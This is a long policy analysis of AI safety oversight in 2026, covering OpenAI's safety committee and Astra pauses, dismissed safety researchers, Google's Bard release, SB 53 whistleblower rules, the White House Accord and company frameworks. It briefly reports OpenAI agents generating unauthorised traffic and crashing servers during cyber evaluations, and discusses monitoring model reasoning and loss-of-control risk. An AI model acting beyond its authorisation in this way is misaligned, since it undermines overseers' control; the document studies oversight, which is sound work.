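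Under the California agreement, the company must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. If the committee still has no staff, either its members do not think they need any or the board has not insisted. Borrowed staff would still be company employees, with the same worries about pay and promotion as the Boeing engineers, so a few analysts on the foundation's own payroll would be more independent.

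The overlap between the two boards is also a problem. Not For Private Gain counts six of the foundation's ten directors in early September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them is D'Angelo, a committee member whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. The agreement's main remedies are a yearly training session on directors' duties to each board and the rule that directors may consider only the mission. These may help a conscientious director but would do little to restrain one who believes that what is good for the company is good for humanity.

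These criticisms come from a small circle. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, for example, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments might prove to be just words on paper. He later signed the 2026 report. He is not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him in the Musk case. Readers can still easily check the criticism about overlapping boards, because the directors' names are public. The claim about staff is less certain because it relies on OpenAI not having announced any, and the company may have assigned people to the committee without saying so.

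On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment counts against the earlier worry that companies will give vetoes only to agreeable people.

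If Christiano serves only on the nonprofit's board, he also meets the requirement to have a second director who serves only on that board by late October 2026. But adding another part-time member, even an expert one, does not give the committee a staff.

Some employees evidently see the committee as a place to appeal. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, they addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), partly to the committee.

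### The pauses over Astra

The strongest evidence that OpenAI will stop work even to its own disadvantage comes from the weeks after the attack. In August it judged that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity ability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It paused a significant part of the model's training and evaluation until the work could meet stricter security requirements. Constantin reports that the new monitoring used about 20% more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was pausing some work but not stopping altogether.

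The pauses were fairly short, at least for OpenAI's largest training run, which restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that, when suitably equipped, it could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model within days. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技 (2026), in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会*, reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, so it presumably approved the release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents by then.

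OpenAI presented these pauses as the company's own measures, and nothing public shows that the committee ordered them or decided when work could resume, so the committee should not be credited with them. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI's managers were willing to slow down after a public embarrassment than that anyone could have forced them to.

OpenAI had set a stopping criterion in advance, as Chevron did after the Richmond fire, but its framework did not specify the safeguards a model at the critical level would need. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as critical. Not For Private Gain therefore describes Astra's safeguards as improvised. They may still have been good, and OpenAI did hold back work until it had put them in place. But neither the committee nor anyone else had a published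 standard to judge them against.

OpenAI has to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, before the first anniversary of its restructuring on 28 October. A useful report would include how many releases the committee reviewed, how long its two formal delays lasted, and when it first heard about the suspicious activity of 27 June. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders cannot judge the committee that way without this information.

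## Safety reviewers overruled or dismissed at Google and OpenAI

Most AI safety reviewers have much less formal power than the directors on OpenAI's committee. Their superiors may reject their assessments, and the company can move or dismiss the reviewers. Google released its chatbot Bard in 2023 after two reviewers had recommended blocking it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the company and the researchers give very different reasons for the dismissals.

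### How Google released Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. Google became less cautious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who directed the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, summed up his message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

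At a meeting that December, Gennai also prepared her staff for lower standards, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored products on their readiness for release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai said 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

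Gennai gave a different account. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the list of risks. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and they approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google said it had limited the launch because of these debates.

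The review was advisory in both accounts, which differ on whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to block the product. Those leaders might have released it either way. A veto would have helped only if the reviewers themselves had held it, because Gennai could have withdrawn a veto that belonged to her group as a whole. A weaker remedy is to send the reviewers' conclusion to the decision-makers unedited, as the dissent reports in OpenAI's new training guidelines may do.

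Google called Bard an "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders expected the public to forgive an experiment's faults. If Gennai described the rules correctly, the label also meant that reviewers could not recommend against a release, much as a hospital can avoid ethics review by calling its research quality improvement. Two employees said ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary in 2023, except for research papers, cloud products and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

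Releasing Bard was less clearly a mistake. Some people at Google thought the company had checked it enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Many of its faults were bad answers, which Google could work on after a limited launch. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily a company can set a review aside than of how much harm this causes.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

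OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. After they published a letter on 8 October, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

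OpenAI has given few details. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a slightly different statement, reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording leaves open whether some of the mishandling involved that work.

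Each of the three described a different conversation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but he says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He says he never got that reason in writing, or any details of what he had said or when.

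Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any and calls the dismissals pretextual. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that Balesni discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

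Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages continued to appear among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

The researchers also deny rumours that they leaked information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their own work. They had heard talk of a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them.

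The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. The researchers acknowledge that Korbak and Balesni had extensive contact with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her, but they say the contacts were part of their jobs and Wang opened the email by accident. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during it, so people could sincerely disagree about what those policies allowed. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing the rules at the time and which specific acts OpenAI says broke them.

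### After the dismissals

The three warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. They asked the company to bring such auditors inside, as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

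By the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it in November as one of its embedded assessors.

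Also in November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack partly on the company's internal culture. If the case goes to trial, more evidence may emerge of how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns.

The dismissals are weak evidence of what would happen to a reviewer who used a veto, because none of the three researchers is known to have had one. But the dismissals could discourage other reviewers. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has published a survey confirming this, but an employee who believes their account has good reason to think that working closely with outsiders is risky.

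Safety reviewers are unusually exposed to this kind of accusation because they handle sensitive information every day and often need to discuss it with people elsewhere. A company must be able to dismiss a reviewer who leaks secrets, so veto power cannot come with a guaranteed job. The veto policy could require the company to give written reasons and get the agreement of someone outside research management before it dismisses a reviewer. Written rules on outside contacts would also make it easier to tell a real breach from a pretext.

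### Other ways to lose power

Google and OpenAI have faced similar accusations after removing people who raised concerns. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The two had led its ethical AI team, and Google had blocked them from publishing a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru had also criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct after she saved work emails to a personal account. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company's main stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but that it also told him he would only have received a warning if he had not written a memo about its security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

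KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that another OpenAI safety executive lost her job after opposing the release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI says in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

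In most of these cases the employer gave a reason other than the person's views on safety. That could be because companies look for a pretext, or because people who fall out with an employer are more likely to break its rules. News reports can't show which is more common, because they rarely cover dismissals that nobody disputes.

Reviewers can also lose their power through reassignment, even if they keep their jobs. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams, to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the team rushing to launch a chatbot in Bing. An executive told them in December that their work was vital, but the company laid them off in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

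Three people involved said that Microsoft ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Crampton replied that key people did have access to the training data. Both accounts may be right if those ethics experts were not among the key people.

Google employees told Bloomberg that the pace of releases in 2023 left too little time to study possible harms. One former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness so strongly that it affected the employee's performance review.

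Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His team did research rather than safety reviews, but a reviewer who wants to run a new test on a large model could also struggle to get enough computing power.

Companies can also restrict what safety staff tell outsiders. Fortune (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, said when he left that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. If Korbak and Balesni are right about why they lost their jobs, reviewers at OpenAI may now be more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, even where the rules allow it.

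Most of these complaints come from employees, many of them anonymous, and few concern people who had formal power to stop work. A veto would help with some of these problems if work could not proceed without the reviewer's approval. A reviewer who lacked time, data or computing power could then refuse to sign until the company provided them, and the research team would bear the delay. However, a veto would not prevent the company from replacing the reviewer.

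### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers since January 2026. As enacted, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. Most members of a paired review team would probably qualify. Staff of an outside evaluator such as METR would not, because they are not the developer's employees.

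The act protects an employee who discloses information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk broadly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

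Large developers must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who made the report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they show that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This makes it harder for the developer to win by pointing to a minor breach of its rules. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. It can also order temporary relief before the case ends, which could help an employee much sooner than the FAA's reviews of complaints at Boeing. But an order to reinstate an employee would not make colleagues share information with them again.

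Korbak's account shows a gap in the law. The act does not list METR as a recipient, so a reviewer punished only for talking to an outside evaluator would probably have no claim under these provisions, even if the company had invited the evaluator in. The reviewer would have a better case if they had also reported the same danger to a manager and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

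### Punishment for a veto

SB 53 does not mention vetoes, but it protects disclosures, and a veto often includes one because a reviewer who refuses to approve a training run will normally tell a superior why. If the reviewer reports a catastrophic danger and has good grounds for believing it exists, the law bars the company from retaliating against the reviewer for that report.

Many sensible vetoes would not meet that standard. A reviewer might stop an evaluation because nobody has checked its sandbox, without reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. By the calculation at the start, stopping can be right when the chance of harm is as low as 1%, which a court might not consider substantial. The definition also excludes less extreme harms. Even if OpenAI had dismissed its safety executive for opposing erotica, which it denies, the catastrophic-risk provision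 would almost certainly not have helped her.

A company could also argue that it punished a reviewer for poor judgement, not for the disclosure. Aviation law handles this better because its ban on interfering with Boeing's engineers also covers their refusals. California's general whistleblower law, which applies alongside SB 53, protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but risky experiments are often legal.

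An AI company could give its reviewers more protection by writing their veto into its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so managers who overrode a veto would be violating the act. A reviewer who reported them to the attorney general would have made a protected disclosure. The company could still remove the veto, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

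## The White House Accord and rival plans for reviewers inside AI companies

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further, and a bill Anthropic drafted would let the government ask a court to block a model. Few of these plans would let a reviewer stop dangerous work, though all of them would help more people notice it.

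### What the Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Microsoft did not. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Under the Accord, each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives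 their reports and must ensure that problems are fixed.

In Mascellino's summary, none of these people can halt a training run, an evaluation or a release. The Accord creates the internal team and gives it something to check, but no authority over the work.

Requiring a team to get problems fixed is a weaker safeguard than letting it stop work. After the server crash at OpenAI in July 2026, for example, a team that only had to confirm the repair could have let the cyber evaluations resume before anyone understood why the agents had caused the crash.

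The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

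The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the control standards. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives it some of the influence a drug company has when it picks an ethics board. An auditor who finds a weak control can prevent later accidents, but can't stop an evaluation that has already run.

The promises are also voluntary. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

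The Accord could still improve on Google's handling of Bard. Two reviewers recommended blocking the chatbot, but their recommendation may never have reached the senior leaders who approved its release. A team that reports directly to a board committee can bypass a manager who softens its conclusions. But the committee may have limited independence. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him.

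As Mascellino describes it, the Accord does not prevent a company from giving its team more power than it requires. The January standards would be a natural place to specify who can stop an evaluation and who decides when it resumes.

### A month for the government to look

The government already had a separate plan to examine models before the public could use them. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that provides for a 30-day review. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The founder of an advisory firm told the outlet that Trump delayed signing the longer version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

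The framework behind the order is voluntary, so the government gets a chance to see a model but has no veto. The framework was also confidential at first. In September, policy advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the President to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what would happen if reviewers found something alarming.

Thirty days may also be too short. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic, and they had far better access than a government reviewer would have.

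### Amodei's plan for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, place evaluators inside those companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

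Unlike the Accord, this plan would let someone outside the company stop a training run. The evaluators would not need a veto if they could report quickly to an official who had one. The main risk is that the official would side with the company. Boeing's engineers have a similar relationship with the FAA, and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against both the engineers and the agency's own specialists.

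The waiting period is useful because reviewers at a company racing to finish its next model would have two or three months to study the current one without needing the courage to ask for a delay. But a wait with a fixed end gives a company little reason to answer difficult questions, unless the government is prepared to block the work when the wait ends. Companies could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger".

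Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Anthropic could bear the cost of resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could.

That is a good reason to limit the law to the few companies training the most powerful models, as Amodei proposes. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would slow Anthropic's own research too. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the evaluators would catch problems. A more practical worry is that the evaluators, who would depend on the company for desks, data and explanations, might gradually adopt its view of the risks.

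### Anthropic's draft bill

The month before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

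A judge would be a more independent reviewer than anyone else in these plans, because no company could dismiss the judge or cut the judge's bonus. A government can misuse a veto as easily as a company can ignore one, so it also matters that officials would need to produce evidence before using the veto to punish a company they disliked.

However, the bill puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to stop. The company could presumably carry on during the case unless the court granted an emergency order. In the example at the start, stopping was worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeded 1%. If a judge wanted proof that harm was more likely than not, the government could act only when the chance exceeded 50%, a threshold 50 times as high. A judge might accept a much lower probability for a very large disaster, but the government would still have to show that the disaster was imminent.

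The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the offshore drilling rule for the same requirement. The strange result of the cement test on the Deepwater Horizon would probably not have met it.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law overrode SB 53's whistleblower protection without replacing it, reviewers could be less secure than they are now.

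### Who decides inside the companies

Developers' own policies give the power to refuse mainly to senior executives. Companies revise these policies often, so the terms of a 2025 version may have changed.

At Anthropic, the policy in force in 2025 left deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also had to approve decisions about training. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and the policy forbade retaliation against them. But a reviewer who thought a model too dangerous could only try to persuade the two executives. In 2024 Anthropic had made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person who could refuse approval also had a leading role in research. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.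 Dropping such a pledge also removes any reviewer's authority that rests on it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named three internal councils that could review and approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. If a model reached that level, the company could release it only after the responsible body had accepted a safety case. A revision that September extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, so they cover some work that a review before public release would miss. But the councils consist of Google's own people, and the framework did not explain what would happen if the chief executive disagreed with them.

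Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 let a leadership team approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. It also set two limits in advance: Meta would not release a model it judged to be high-risk, and would stop developing one that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. These limits resemble Chevron's shutdown criteria, but Meta's leaders decided whether a model had crossed them.

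Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, was the clearest about who had final authority. Staff prepared a recommendation, and the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decided whether to deploy. Employees could raise concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promised to protect them from retaliation.

None of these policies gave a binding veto to the staff who test the models. Leaving the decision to executives has some advantages, since they can see the whole company and are harder for a research manager to intimidate. But they are also responsible for the company's products and revenue, and they learn about problems from people whose careers they control. OpenAI's committee of directors is further removed from those pressures, though it depends on the company's staff for information.

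### What the EU code adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers a reviewer's position in more detail. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a company divides responsibility for severe risks among its leaders. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles them, and a senior executive supports and monitors the work. Under the code's recommended arrangement, this executive must not also run research or product development, so a chief scientist could not fill the role. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement goes further than the Accord and would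 help with complaints like Jan Leike's about a shortage of computing power at OpenAI.

The code also asks companies to give risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments, and not to punish workers who report such risks to the authorities. It does not give the staff a veto. The company promises to continue developing, using or selling a model only if the company itself judges the risks acceptable.

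The AI Act provides the outside power to stop a model by letting the European Commission restrict its sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. This is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but it is less useful against an internal evaluation in California, which may end before the Commission learns of it.

| Plan | Reviewer | Power | Override | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
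| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal government | Voluntary 30-day review, no veto | The company can decline the review | The company cannot remove the government |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Check controls and see that problems are fixed; no stated power to halt work | Managers can continue unless the board intervenes | None described |
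| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, and the government | The government could block risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models | Would depend on the law | Evaluators' security would depend on who employs them |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government and a court | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The judge can refuse | The company cannot remove the judge |
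| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve or refuse training and deployment | Safety staff could not overrule them | Ban on retaliation against staff who report breaches |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Internal councils | Accept or reject safety cases | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | Leadership team | Approve or refuse a release | Not specified | Not specified |
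| Microsoft's framework, 2025 | Executives in charge of AI governance | Final decision on deployment | Not specified | Ban on retaliation against staff who raise concerns |
| EU code, 2025 | Board committee or independent body, and a separate risk executive | Oversee and monitor risk; the Commission can restrict or withdraw models under the AI Act | The company judges which risks are acceptable | Ban on retaliation against workers who inform the authorities |
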